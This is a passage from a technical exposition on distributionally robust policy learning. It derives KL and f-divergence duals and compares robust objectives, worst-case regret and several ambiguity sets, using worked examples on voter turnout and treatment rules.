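The last expectation is the KL divergence of $Q$ from $Q_\alpha$, the distribution with density ratio $L_\alpha$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $L = L_\alpha$. The candidate is therefore the minimiser, and the minimum is

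$$g(\alpha) = -\alpha\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-Z/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta.$$

Every $g(\alpha)$ is a lower bound on the robust value, whatever the price. To see that the best of these bounds is exact, differentiate:

$$g'(\alpha) = \mathrm{KL}(Q_\alpha\,\|\,P) - \delta.$$

As $\alpha$ falls, $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\alpha\|P)$ rises from zero. At the price where it equals $\delta$, the distribution $Q_\alpha$ lies on the edge of the ball and the bracket in the Lagrangian vanishes, so the average reward under $Q_\alpha$ is exactly $g(\alpha)$. Hence

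$$V_\delta(\pi) = \sup_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

When the radius $\delta$ is at least $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the lowest possible reward, no positive $\alpha$ gives a divergence of $\delta$. The supremum is then at $\alpha = 0$, and the robust value is the lowest possible reward, as with the empirical distribution above.

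The same formula appears in *model-free* reinforcement learning, where a system learns from sampled transitions without a model of its environment. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) applies it to the worst-case distribution of the next state and attributes it to Donsker-Varadhan duality, a classical identity relating the KL divergence to the logarithm of an average exponential.

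The dual is useful for policy learning because its expectation is under $P$, the distribution behind the log, so we can estimate it using propensity weights. It also replaces the inner minimum over distributions with a maximum over $\alpha$, which can be combined with the maximum over policies. For a fixed $\alpha$, the best policy minimizes $\mathbb E_P[e^{-Y(\pi(X))/\alpha}]$. For a fixed policy, $g$ is concave in $\alpha$, so the best $\alpha$ is easy to find. Blanchet and colleagues alternate between these two steps. Neither step lowers the objective, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum because the problem is not jointly concave in the policy and $\alpha$.

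### The worst case tilts towards low rewards

The worst-case ratio $L_\alpha$ is an *exponential tilt*. If two people's rewards differ by $d$, it gives the one with the lower reward $e^{d/\alpha}$ times the other's weight. A larger radius means a smaller $\alpha$ and a steeper tilt. When $\alpha$ reaches zero, all the weight is on people with the lowest possible reward.

The context affects the weight only through the reward. In the earlier example, where turnout is 20 per cent among the young and 40 per cent among the old, the worst case at a KL radius of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.17 to people who vote and 1.36 to people who do not. Because the young are less likely to vote, their share of the population rises, but only from 50 to 56 per cent. The worst case over the joint ball is almost entirely concept shift here, since turnout falls much more, from 20 to 3 per cent among the young and from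 40 to 8 per cent among the old.

The tilt is simple for a normal distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that the worst case for a linear function of normal variables is another normal distribution with a shifted mean and the same covariance. If the reward has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilt lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\alpha$. The optimal multiplier is $\alpha = \sigma/\sqrt{2\delta}$, and the robust value is $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$.

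When the reward of every action is normal given the context and the policy class is unrestricted, Blanchet and colleagues show that the robust policy takes the action with the largest

$$\mu_a(x) - \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\alpha^*},$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the optimal price for that policy. All contexts share one $\alpha^*$, so changing the rewards in one group can change the best action in another. In their simulation, three actions have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If $\alpha^*$ were 1, the penalties would be 0.02, 0.125 and 0.32, and the most variable action would need a mean 0.30 higher than the least variable one. At a radius of 0.2 their robust policy does take the most variable action in fewer contexts than the ordinary policy, and the least variable one in more.

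### The dual for other divergences

For a general convex $f$, a second multiplier $\eta$ enforces the constraint $\mathbb E_P[L]=1$. The Lagrangian is then an average of separate problems, one for each outcome, and each involves only the value of $L$ there. The solution uses the *convex conjugate* $f^*(s) = \sup_t\{st - f(t)\}$. In terms of rewards, the dual that Duchi and Namkoong give is

$$V_\delta(\pi) = \sup_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta\in\mathbb R}\Big\{\eta-\lambda\delta-\lambda\,\mathbb E_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\eta - Y(\pi(X))}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

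For KL, the conjugate is $e^s - 1$ and the optimal $\eta$ is $-\lambda\log\mathbb E_P[e^{-Z/\lambda}]$. Substituting it back gives the one-variable formula, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$.

In the Cressie-Read family with $k>1$, it is $\lambda$ that drops out. With $k_* = k/(k-1)$ and $c_k(\delta) = (1+k(k-1)\delta)^{1/k}$,

$$V_\delta(\pi) = \sup_{\eta\in\mathbb R}\Big\{\eta - c_k(\delta)\,\mathbb E_P\Big[\big(\eta - Y(\pi(X))\big)_+^{k_*}\Big]^{1/k_*}\Big\},$$

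where the subscript $+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Only rewards below $\eta$ enter the expectation, which is why Duchi and Namkoong describe the robust objective as one about the tail. The worst-case weights are proportional to $(\eta - Z)_+^{1/(k-1)}$. For the chi-squared divergence, $k=2$, they fall in a straight line as the reward rises and reach zero at $\eta$, so people with higher rewards can vanish from the worst case altogether. An exponential tilt never removes anyone while $\alpha$ is positive. Setting $k_*=1$ and replacing $c_k(\delta)$ with $1/\beta$ gives the conditional value at risk at level $\beta$.

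The exponents also determine how heavy the lower tail of the rewards can be. The chi-squared dual requires that tail to have a finite second moment. The KL dual requires the average of $e^{-Z/\alpha}$ to be finite for some $\alpha$, which fails if very low rewards are not rare enough. Bounded rewards satisfy both conditions.

### A gamble against a certain reward

Suppose action A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while action B pays 0.55 for certain. Ordinary policy learning chooses A, which has the higher mean. At a KL radius of 0.1, the dual function for A is

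$$g(\alpha) = -\alpha\log\big(0.6\,e^{-1/\alpha}+0.4\big)-0.1\,\alpha.$$

| $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.11 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(\alpha)$ | 0.316 | 0.377 | 0.378 | 0.339 |

The maximum is about 0.378, near $\alpha = 1.11$. There the outcome that pays has weight 0.63 and the outcome that does not has weight 1.56, so the probability of payment falls from 0.6 to 0.378. Working directly with the divergence confirms this:

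$$0.378\log\frac{0.378}{0.6}+0.622\log\frac{0.622}{0.4}\approx 0.100.$$

B always gives a reward of 0.55, so reweighting outcomes cannot lower its value, and its robust value is 0.55 at any radius. A's robust value drops below 0.55 once the radius exceeds about 0.005, so B is the robust choice at a radius of 0.1 and at much smaller radii.

Lam's expansion for small radii explains why such a small ball is enough. For the lowest expected reward it reads

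$$V_\delta = \mathbb E_P[Z]-\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_P(Z)}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3\,\mathrm{Var}_P(Z)}\,\delta+O(\delta^{3/2}),$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. A's variance is 0.24, so the first two terms give $0.6-\sqrt{0.048}\approx 0.381$, close to the exact 0.378. With the third term the approximation is 0.374, which is slightly worse. At a radius of 0.01 the third term helps: the exact value is 0.5302, and the approximations are 0.5307 without it and 0.5301 with it. For the chi-squared divergence the first two terms are exact provided that they imply no negative weights, so 0.381 is also A's exact robust value in a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1.

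Because the loss grows with the square root of the radius, making the ball a hundred times smaller reduces the loss only tenfold. At a radius of 0.001, A still loses about 0.022. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) shows more generally that, under mild conditions, a distributionally robust problem with a small radius is a trade-off between the mean and a measure of the spread of the outcomes. In Lam's expansion that measure is the standard deviation.

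Mean minus standard deviation is not a safe substitute for the robust value, because it penalises rewards above the mean as well as those below it. Suppose action C gives a reward of 0.55 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, so that it never gives less than B and sometimes gives more. At a radius of 0.1, the first two terms give C only 0.535, which would rank it below B, while its exact robust value is 0.5504. The exact objective never ranks a policy below one that gives everybody the same reward or less, because the first policy's average is at least as high under every distribution in the ball.

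### When robust and ordinary learning choose the same policy

The robust objective changed the decision in that example, but it cannot do so when every reward is 0 or 1 and the ball is joint, except in one kind of tie. The argument has four steps.

1. The mean of a 0/1 reward determines its whole distribution. Two policies with a turnout of 30 per cent have the same distribution of $Y(\pi(X))$, even if different people vote.
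2. A joint ball allows the density ratio to depend on the reward itself. The robust value is then the lowest turnout whose divergence from the policy's ordinary turnout is at most $\delta$, as in the earlier voting example.
3. The robust value is therefore $V_\delta(\pi)=h(V(\pi))$, where the function $h$ depends on the radius but not on the policy.
4. The function $h$ never decreases, and it increases strictly wherever it is positive. Suppose turnout can fall from 40 to 12 per cent within the radius. A starting point of 35 per cent is closer to 12, so part of the radius remains and turnout can fall further.

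Of two policies, the one with the higher ordinary value therefore also has the higher robust value, unless both robust values are zero. The figures for a KL ball of radius 0.2 are as follows.

| Ordinary value | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The robust value is zero whenever the ordinary value is at most $1-e^{-\delta}$, which is 0.18 here. If at least one policy in the class exceeds that level, the robust and ordinary optimal policies are the same. Otherwise every policy has a robust value of zero, so even the worst is robust-optimal. When success is rare, a small radius is enough to cause this. For example, if the best offer persuades 2 per cent of customers to buy, any radius above about 0.02 makes the robust value of every offer zero.

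The result also holds for the estimates Blanchet and colleagues compute from a log. With 0/1 rewards, their robust estimate is $h$ applied to the self-normalised estimate of the ordinary value, so the same policy maximises both whenever the best robust estimate is positive. The robust estimate can still serve as a cautious forecast, but computing it does not improve the choice of policy.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the corresponding result for classification, where the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For any f-divergence ball, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, except where the worst-case error has reached 1. Training on a smooth loss instead of the error count, as is usual, does not restore robustness. They show that, for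 a classifier with a single real-valued output, any stationary point of worst-case training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, and the goal of training is still the best classifier for the original distribution.

The equivalence between the robust and ordinary objectives fails if one of its premises does, for example when costs differ between actions. Suppose that turnout is 30 per cent without a letter and 40 per cent with the neighbours letter, and that the costs are 0.30 and 0.38, as in Blanchet and colleagues. The ordinary values are 0 and 0.02, so sending the letter is better. At a KL radius of 0.2, the worst-case turnouts are 5 and 12 per cent, which gives robust values of −0.25 and −0.26, so sending nothing is better. Without costs, the two objectives would have the same optimal policy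 in the Michigan data. A cost common to all actions would not break the equivalence, because it would lower every value by the same amount.

The equivalence also fails when rewards can take more than two values. B's reward of 0.55 lies between A's two possible rewards, so the mean no longer determines the distribution. If the reward were the amount a customer spends or the number of days a patient survives, two policies with equal means could have very different lower tails.

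The remaining way is to restrict the set so that the density ratio cannot depend freely on the outcome. The policy with 20 per cent turnout among the young and 40 per cent among the old has a higher ordinary value than one with 29 per cent in both groups, 0.30 against 0.29. If only the age mix can change, by a KL divergence of at most 0.2, the first policy's value can fall to 0.24, while the second's stays at 0.29.

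Hu and colleagues propose a restriction of this sort for classification. The user sorts the training data into groups, and only the proportions of the groups may change. They tested it on eight datasets, with the classes as groups and a KL radius of 0.5. Training against the unrestricted ball gave a higher average ordinary error than standard training on all eight. The grouped method had the lowest worst-case error over class proportions on seven and tied with standard training on the eighth. On a letter-recognition dataset, it reduced that worst-case error from 36.6 to 22.5 per cent but raised the ordinary error from 14.3 to 19.3 per cent. The evaluation used the same kind of shift as the training, so it supports the method only where the user has chosen the right groups.

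### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

A low worst-case value can mean that a policy is bad or that the environment is bad for every policy. *Worst-case regret* separates the two by comparing the policy, under each distribution, with the best policy for that distribution:

$$\sup_{Q\in\,\mathcal U(\delta)}\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\Big\{\mathbb E_Q\big[Y(\pi'(X))\big]-\mathbb E_Q\big[Y(\pi(X))\big]\Big\}.$$

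Suppose the ambiguity set contains only two distributions. A safe action has an average reward of 0.3 under both, and a risky one has an average reward of 0.9 under the first and 0.25 under the second.

| Action | First distribution | Second distribution | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Risky | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The safe action has the better worst-case value, but the risky action has the better worst-case regret. Someone who maximises worst-case value gives up 0.60 in the good environment to gain 0.05 in the bad one. That may be right for a clinic that must not fall below a minimum standard, but it would usually be a strange decision for a firm choosing between advertisements.

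Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue for regret because worst-case risk gives too much influence to noisy distributions. In their example, the task is to estimate a mean under squared loss, and the only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risks of the two estimates are 0.04 and 0.25 under the first distribution, and 0.29 and 0.26 under the second. The worst-case risk is therefore lower for 0.6 (0.26) than for 0.3 (0.29), but 0.25 of the risk under the second distribution is noise that no estimate can remove. The worst-case regret is lower for 0.3 (0.03) than for 0.6 (0.21), and 0.3 is the better compromise between the true means of 0.1 and 0.5. For squared loss, as *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*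 (2024) points out, regret depends only on distances from the true regression function, so the noise cancels.

They also give an example that favours worst-case risk. Three prediction rules have risks of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 under one distribution, and of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 under another. Worst-case regret selects the second rule, whose regret is 0.5 under both distributions. Worst-case risk selects the third rule, which is almost as good as the second under the first distribution and far better under the second distribution. The two criteria disagree because regret under the first distribution is measured against the first rule, which is useless under the second distribution.

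Blanchet and colleagues do not use worst-case regret for a different reason, which is that it does not shrink to zero as the log grows, even if the policy may randomise. This is because it compares the policy with one chosen in full knowledge of the new environment. In the example with the safe and risky actions, someone who knows both distributions exactly still has a worst-case regret of at least 0.05 without randomising, or 0.046 if they randomise and take the risky action 92 per cent of the time. Robust regret can fall to zero because its benchmark is the best robust value a single policy can achieve.

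This makes robust regret a more convenient measure of learning, but it is a weak argument against using worst-case regret as an objective, because a learner can approach the lowest achievable worst-case regret even if that minimum is positive. Agarwal and Zhang prove such a guarantee for supervised learning when no density ratio exceeds $B$, with an excess over the minimum of order $B/\sqrt n$. Their result does not directly apply to KL balls, which do not in general bound the density ratio.

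### Value and gain over a baseline

A decision maker who already has a baseline policy may care more about improving on it than about the level of the outcome. Under one fixed distribution, both objectives rank policies the same way, because subtracting the baseline's value shifts every policy's score by the same amount. The rankings can differ in the worst case, because the baseline's value changes with the distribution.

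Suppose a population is half young and half old, and that 20 per cent of the young and 60 per cent of the old vote without a letter. A letter raises turnout by 8 percentage points among the young and 10 among the old, but the budget covers only one group. If only the age mix can vary, within a KL radius of 0.2, the young share of the population can range from about 19.5 to 80.5 per cent.

| Letters go to | Ordinary value | Worst-case value | Worst-case gain over no letters |
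|---|---|---|---|
| The young | 0.44 | 0.342 | 0.016 |
| The old | 0.45 | 0.298 | 0.020 |

If we maximise worst-case value, we write to young voters. They vote less, so the worst distribution has many of them, and letters to them then reach most of the population. If we maximise the worst-case gain instead, we write to old voters, because the worst distribution is then the one in which the group that gets the letters is smallest, and old voters benefit more per letter.

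Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, takes the worst case of a different kind of gain. There are two actions, treating ($\pi(x)=1$) and not treating ($\pi(x)=0$), and $\tau(x)$ is the average effect of treatment on people with context $x$. The gain over a policy that does the opposite for everyone is $\mathbb E_Q[(2\pi(X)-1)\,\tau(X)]$, and the objective is its lowest value over $Q$. The gain over treating nobody is $\mathbb E_Q[\pi(X)\tau(X)]$, which Mandal mentions as a separate objective to which the analysis extends. The first gain is twice the second minus $\mathbb E_Q[\tau(X)]$, so the two rank policies identically under a fixed distribution but may rank them differently in the worst case.

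Suppose a letter raises turnout by 10 percentage points among the young and lowers it by 6 among the old, and the campaign must write to everyone or to no one. With the same age mixes as before, writing to everyone has a worst-case gain over no letters of −0.029, so sending nothing, with a gain of zero, is better. Under Mandal's objective, writing to everyone scores −0.029 and sending nothing scores −0.069, so writing is better. Measuring the gain over current practice favours keeping that practice, because its own gain is zero under every distribution. Mandal's abstract describes the objective as worst-case policy value, but it can select a different policy from the one selected by the value that Blanchet and colleagues use.

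With a joint ball, the robust gain cannot in general be identified from logged data. The KL dual for a gain requires the average of $e^{-(Y(\pi(X))-Y(b(X)))/\alpha}$, where $b$ is the baseline policy. This average depends on how each person's two potential outcomes vary together, but the log contains only one of them. Suppose each of two actions succeeds for half the population. If both succeed for the same people, the difference in outcomes is always zero, so the robust gain is zero. If each succeeds exactly where the other fails, the difference is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the robust gain at a KL radius of 0.2 is −0.61. A randomised log would look the same in both cases. Worst-case regret over a joint ball has the same problem because it also compares two policies' outcomes for the same people. Mandal's objective avoids this problem by using the average effect in each context,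 which can be estimated from a log, and letting only the distribution of contexts vary.

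## Joint, covariate-only and concept-only ambiguity sets

The joint ball allows any change in contexts and outcomes whose total divergence stays within the radius, but the analyst often knows which kind of change to expect. A campaign that writes to the same city a year later faces nearly the same voters, who may respond differently. A hospital that opens a second site may treat a different mix of patients, but the drugs work as before. Narrowing the set to the expected kind of change raises the worst-case value and can change which policy is best.

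### Three sets and a factored one

Under $Q$, the contexts have distribution $Q_X$, and the potential outcomes given the context have distribution $Q_{Y\mid X}$. The sets below use the KL divergence.

- The *joint set* contains every $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\delta$.
- The *covariate-only set* fixes $Q_{Y\mid X}=P_{Y\mid X}$ and requires $\mathrm{KL}(Q_X\,\|\,P_X)\le\delta$. Its density ratios depend on the context alone.
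- The *concept-only set* fixes $Q_X=P_X$ and requires $\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y\mid X=x}\,\|\,P_{Y\mid X=x})\le\delta$ in every context $x$.

Mu, Chandak and colleagues, in *Factored DRO* (2022), let both parts change but give each its own radius. They have elections in mind. Between one election and the next, the share of single-person households in a city may change, and letters may lose force as technology develops. With radius $\delta_X$ for the contexts and $\delta_Y$ for the rewards, the value of a policy over their *factored set* is

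$$\inf_{\mathrm{KL}(Q_X\|P_X)\le\delta_X}\;\mathbb E_{X\sim Q_X}\Big[\;\inf_{\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y\mid X}\|P_{Y\mid X})\le\delta_Y}\mathbb E_{Q_{Y\mid X}}\big[Y(\pi(X))\big]\Big].$$

Setting $\delta_Y=0$ gives the covariate-only value, and setting $\delta_X=0$ gives the concept-only value that Wang and colleagues study. The two infima suggest a two-step way to compute the joint value. The first step finds the worst-case reward of each action in each context, which does not depend on the policy. The second step treats these as the rewards and solves a second KL problem over the contexts.

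Mu and colleagues bound the reward distribution of each action separately, whereas Wang and colleagues bound the joint distribution of all the potential outcomes. The two bounds give the same worst-case value for a policy that picks one action per context, because only that action's reward counts. If the policy randomises, the separate bounds give a lower value, because every action's reward distribution can shift by the full radius at once.

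### How the KL divergence splits

The density ratio of $Q$ to $P$ is the ratio for the context times the ratio for the outcomes given the context. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging under $Q$ gives the *chain rule*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q_X\,\|\,P_X)+\mathbb E_{X\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y\mid X}\,\|\,P_{Y\mid X})\big].$$

For any distribution in the concept-only set of radius $\delta$, the first term is zero and the second is an average of numbers that are each at most $\delta$. The sum is therefore at most $\delta$, so the distribution lies in the joint ball of the same radius. The same is true of the covariate-only set, where the second term is zero instead. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the joint robust value never exceeds the concept-only or covariate-only value at the same radius.

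The factored set with radii $\delta_X$ and $\delta_Y$ lies inside the joint ball of radius $\delta_X+\delta_Y$. If both radii equal $\delta$, the set does not generally lie inside the joint ball of radius $\delta$.

For other f-divergences the two inclusions still hold, but the radii do not simply add. Under the chi-squared divergence with $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, two radii of 0.1 can combine to a joint divergence of 0.22.

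The joint ball bounds the conditional divergence only on average over contexts, which is weaker than a bound in every context. In the earlier example, young and old voters have turnouts of 20 and 40 per cent. At a joint radius of 0.2, the change in age mix accounts for 0.007 of the worst-case distribution's divergence. Changes in turnout account for the rest, with a conditional divergence of 0.13 among the young and 0.27 among the old. This distribution is outside the concept-only set of radius 0.2, both because the age mix has changed and because the divergence among the old exceeds 0.2.

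An analyst can also hold the context distribution fixed and bound the conditional divergence on average, in which case the worst-case change may be concentrated on a few people. At an average radius of 0.2, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population could change by a divergence of 20, which is enough to reduce its reward to the minimum unless the minimum is extremely rare. The average bound suits a firm that fears losing one market segment altogether. A bound in every context is for changes that may affect everyone, but only by a limited amount each.

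### Two cases that the joint ball cannot tell apart

Consider two cases, each with two equally likely contexts. In the first, the reward is always 1 in one context and always 0 in the other. In the second, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability in each context. Both cases have an ordinary value of 0.5 and the same overall reward distribution.

When rewards are certain, reweighting outcomes within a context has no effect, so the concept-only value stays at 0.5. Changing the mix of contexts does have an effect. The share $q$ of the good context can fall until

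$$q\log 2q+(1-q)\log 2(1-q)=0.2,$$

which gives $q\approx0.195$. With coins the two answers swap. Both contexts have a mean of 0.5, so no change in their mix matters, but the probability of success can fall to 0.195 within each. The joint value is 0.195 in both cases, because the joint ball depends on the distribution of $Y(\pi(X))$ and ignores which part of its variation comes from the context.

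The table adds the voters and two versions of the factored set. Apart from those two, every set has radius 0.2.

| Case | Ordinary | Covariate-only | Concept-only | Joint | Factored, 0.1 and 0.1 | Factored, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain rewards, 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.195 | 0.50 | 0.195 | 0.280 | 0.195 |
| Fair coin in both contexts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.280 | 0.195 |
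| Turnout 20% young, 40% old | 0.30 | 0.239 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.026 |

A factored set with equal radii cannot separate the first two cases either. It helps only if the analyst has reason to choose different radii. With a radius of 0.2 for the contexts and 0.05 for the rewards, the first case has a value of 0.195 and the second 0.343. The last column shows that a factored set can be more conservative than the joint ball if the analyst uses the same radius for both contexts and rewards.

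The sets can disagree about which policy to prefer. The policy with turnouts of 20 and 40 per cent has the same ordinary value and the same joint value as one with 30 per cent in both groups. The covariate-only set favours the even policy, as in the previous section's comparison, but the concept-only set favours the uneven one, with a worst-case value of 0.060 against 0.050. Turnout cannot fall below zero, so a group that seldom votes can lose only a little, while the group with high turnout keeps more of it. In general, the worst-case success rate is a convex function of the ordinary one. Someone who chose the concept-only set to guard against unequal outcomes would therefore end up favouring the more unequal policy.

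With binary rewards, the joint ball fails because the robust and ordinary optimal policies coincide. Mu and colleagues expect the factored set to mitigate this failure, but its concept-only part does not do so when the policy class is unrestricted. Within each context, the action with the highest success rate also has the highest worst-case success rate, apart from ties at zero. The two policies can differ because of the change in contexts, a restricted policy class, or different radii for different actions, which Mu and colleagues note is possible but requires choosing more radii.

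### The concept-only dual

With the contexts fixed, the worst case in one context places no constraint on the worst case in another. The KL dual of the previous section therefore applies to each conditional distribution separately. Writing $Z=Y(\pi(X))$ as before,

$$V^{\mathrm{concept}}_\delta(\pi)=\mathbb E_P\Big[\sup_{\alpha\ge0}\big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-Z/\alpha}\mid X\big]-\alpha\delta\big\}\Big].$$

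The maximising $\alpha$ is now a function $\alpha(x)$, whereas the joint ball has a single $\alpha$ for everybody.

Wang and colleagues use an equivalent form with a second function $\eta(x)$. For each context they minimise the conditional average of

$$\ell(Z;\alpha,\eta)=\alpha\,e^{-(Z+\eta)/\alpha-1}+\eta+\alpha\delta,$$

and the robust value is minus the average of these minima. To recover the first form, set the derivative in $\eta$ to zero. This gives $\eta=\alpha\log\mathbb E_P[e^{-Z/\alpha}\mid X]-\alpha$, and substituting it back leaves $\alpha\log\mathbb E_P[e^{-Z/\alpha}\mid X]+\alpha\delta$. The extra function is useful because the logarithm has gone. The logarithm of a conditional average is hard to estimate when each context appears once in the log, but $\ell$ can be evaluated record by record and averaged, so finding $\alpha(x)$ and $\eta(x)$ becomes a regression problem.

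If the conditional divergence is bounded only on average, the same Lagrangian argument gives a dual between the other two. Side by side, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{joint:}\quad & \sup_{\alpha\ge0}\big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P[e^{-Z/\alpha}]-\alpha\delta\big\},\\
\text{average bound:}\quad & \sup_{\alpha\ge0}\big\{-\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\big[\log\mathbb E_P[e^{-Z/\alpha}\mid X]\big]-\alpha\delta\big\},\\
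\text{every context:}\quad & \mathbb E_P\big[\sup_{\alpha\ge0}\big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P[e^{-Z/\alpha}\mid X]-\alpha\delta\big\}\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line moves the average over contexts outside the logarithm, which cannot lower the value because the logarithm is concave. The third line gives each context its own $\alpha$, which cannot lower the value either. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, one with a reward of 0 or 1 decided by a fair coin and the other with a constant reward of 0.5. At a radius of 0.2, the three values are 0.280, 0.293 and 0.347. Bounding the average divergence gives a lower value than bounding the divergence in every context, because the radius left unused in the constant context can be applied to the coin context.

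Using a separate multiplier for each context makes the policy easier to find and explain. If the policy class is unrestricted, the best action in a context depends only on the rewards in that context. Wang and colleagues use this separation to fit $\alpha$ and $\eta$ once for each action instead of once for each policy, of which there may be infinitely many.

The joint and concept-only sets also penalise variable rewards differently. For normally distributed rewards, the joint ball's penalty for action $a$ is $\sigma_a^2/(2\alpha^*)$, where $\alpha^*$ depends on the whole population. The concept-only penalty is $\sigma_a(x)\sqrt{2\delta}$, which is proportional to the standard deviation and does not depend on other contexts. With a radius of $\delta = 0.2$, standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give concept-only penalties of 0.13, 0.32 and 0.51.

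The theory of Wang and colleagues requires $\alpha(x)$ to be positive, which they ensure by assuming that, for each action and almost every context, the lowest possible reward has probability below $e^{-\delta}$. Any continuously distributed reward satisfies this assumption. A reward of 0 or 1 satisfies it at a radius of $\delta=0.2$ only if every action succeeds more than 18 per cent of the time in almost every context. Deterministic rewards never satisfy it, since their lowest value has probability 1. The concept-only value of 0.5 in the first test case is still correct, with $\alpha(x)=0$, but their estimation results do not cover it.

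### When a change in contexts affects the best policy

Let $\mu_a(x)=\mathbb E_P[Y(a)\mid X=x]$ be the mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$. Under pure covariate shift these means stay the same and only a weight $w(X)\ge0$ on the contexts changes. For any policy,

$$\mathbb E_P\big[w(X)\,\mu_{\pi(X)}(X)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_P\big[w(X)\,\max_a\mu_a(X)\big],$$

with equality for the policy that takes the best action in each context. That policy does not depend on $w$. It is the best one under every distribution in the covariate-only set, so it also has the highest worst-case value. If the class contains this policy and the log is large enough to find it, the robust objective adds nothing.

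Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, make this observation for two treatments and then turn to restricted classes of rules. In their example, patients have two characteristics, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and treatment has an average effect of $X_2-X_1^3+2X_1$. The ideal boundary between patients to treat and patients not to treat is therefore a cubic curve, but the rule must be a straight line. The characteristics are normally distributed around (0, 0) in training and around (1.47, 1.96) in deployment. A line that separates patients well near the first centre may not do so near the second.

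| Linear rule | Training value | Deployment value |
|---|---|---|
| Best for training | 0.998 | 0.293 |
| Robust | 0.625 | 4.823 |
| Best for deployment | not reported | 5.310 |

In deployment, the ordinary rule loses 94 per cent of the value that a linear rule can achieve, and the robust rule loses 9 per cent. In training, the robust rule loses 37 per cent. This example favours the robust rule. The shift has a KL divergence of 3.0, fifteen times the radius used in the cases above, and lies almost exactly on the edge of the set. Across the many shifts of the centre that Mo and colleagues tried, the robust rule's advantage ranged from −37.4 to 85.3 percentage points of lost value, and the example in the table is the highest of these.

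Their objective, like Mandal's, is the worst-case gain over a rule that does the opposite for everyone. It depends only on the treatment effect in each context, so the set also allows some changes in outcomes. For example, the objective does not change if each patient's health declines by the same amount with and without treatment. The size of the effect may also change, as long as its sign stays the same in every context. The weight on a context then includes the ratio of the new effect to the old one, and the combined weights must satisfy the same bounds as before.

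Mu and colleagues note that a policy class might lack the best policy because it is restricted to simple rules, which may be easier to interpret or have lower variance, or because relevant variables are missing from the log. They add that very flexible models can have a similar problem, because they may fit the sample without learning what to do in rare contexts. A covariate-only objective gives more weight to mistakes in those contexts, but it adds no evidence about which action is right.

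### Why weighting individual outcomes gives the wrong answer

The covariate-only worst case reweights contexts, so what matters about a context is its mean reward under the policy, $\mu_\pi(x)=\mathbb E_P[Z\mid X=x]$. The KL dual is

$$V^{\mathrm{cov}}_\delta(\pi)=\sup_{\alpha\ge0}\big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-\mu_\pi(X)/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\big\}.$$

Replacing the unknown mean $\mu_\pi(X_i)$ with the logged reward $Y_i$, as one does when estimating an ordinary average, turns the formula into the dual of the joint ball. The average of $e^{-Z/\alpha}$ in a context is at least $e^{-\mu_\pi/\alpha}$, and it is strictly larger if rewards vary there, so random variation lowers the result. In the coin example, the correct value is 0.5 because the contexts are identical. The substitution gives 0.195 because it treats people whose coin came up tails as though they were a kind of person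 who might become more common.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) studies this problem for prediction. Its covariate-only set contains every subpopulation, defined by context, that makes up at least a given share of the population. In the paper's example, 15 per cent of the data have $X$ below zero, and their outcome is exactly $|X|$. The other 85 per cent have $X$ above zero, and their outcome is $|X|$ plus a large random error. The model is a straight line through the origin, so it cannot fit both sides exactly. Ordinary training picks a slope of 1, which suits the majority and gives an average absolute error of 1 on the left and about 0.8 on the right. Training against the joint set does not fix the poor fit on the left, because the points with the largest losses are mostly noisy points on the right. Only the covariate-only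 method found a line that fits both groups.

In a finite log, requiring the weights to depend only on the context often imposes no restriction. If no two records have the same context, any set of weights on the records is a function of the context. The covariate-only set is then the same as the joint set, unless the analyst adds information about how contexts relate to each other.

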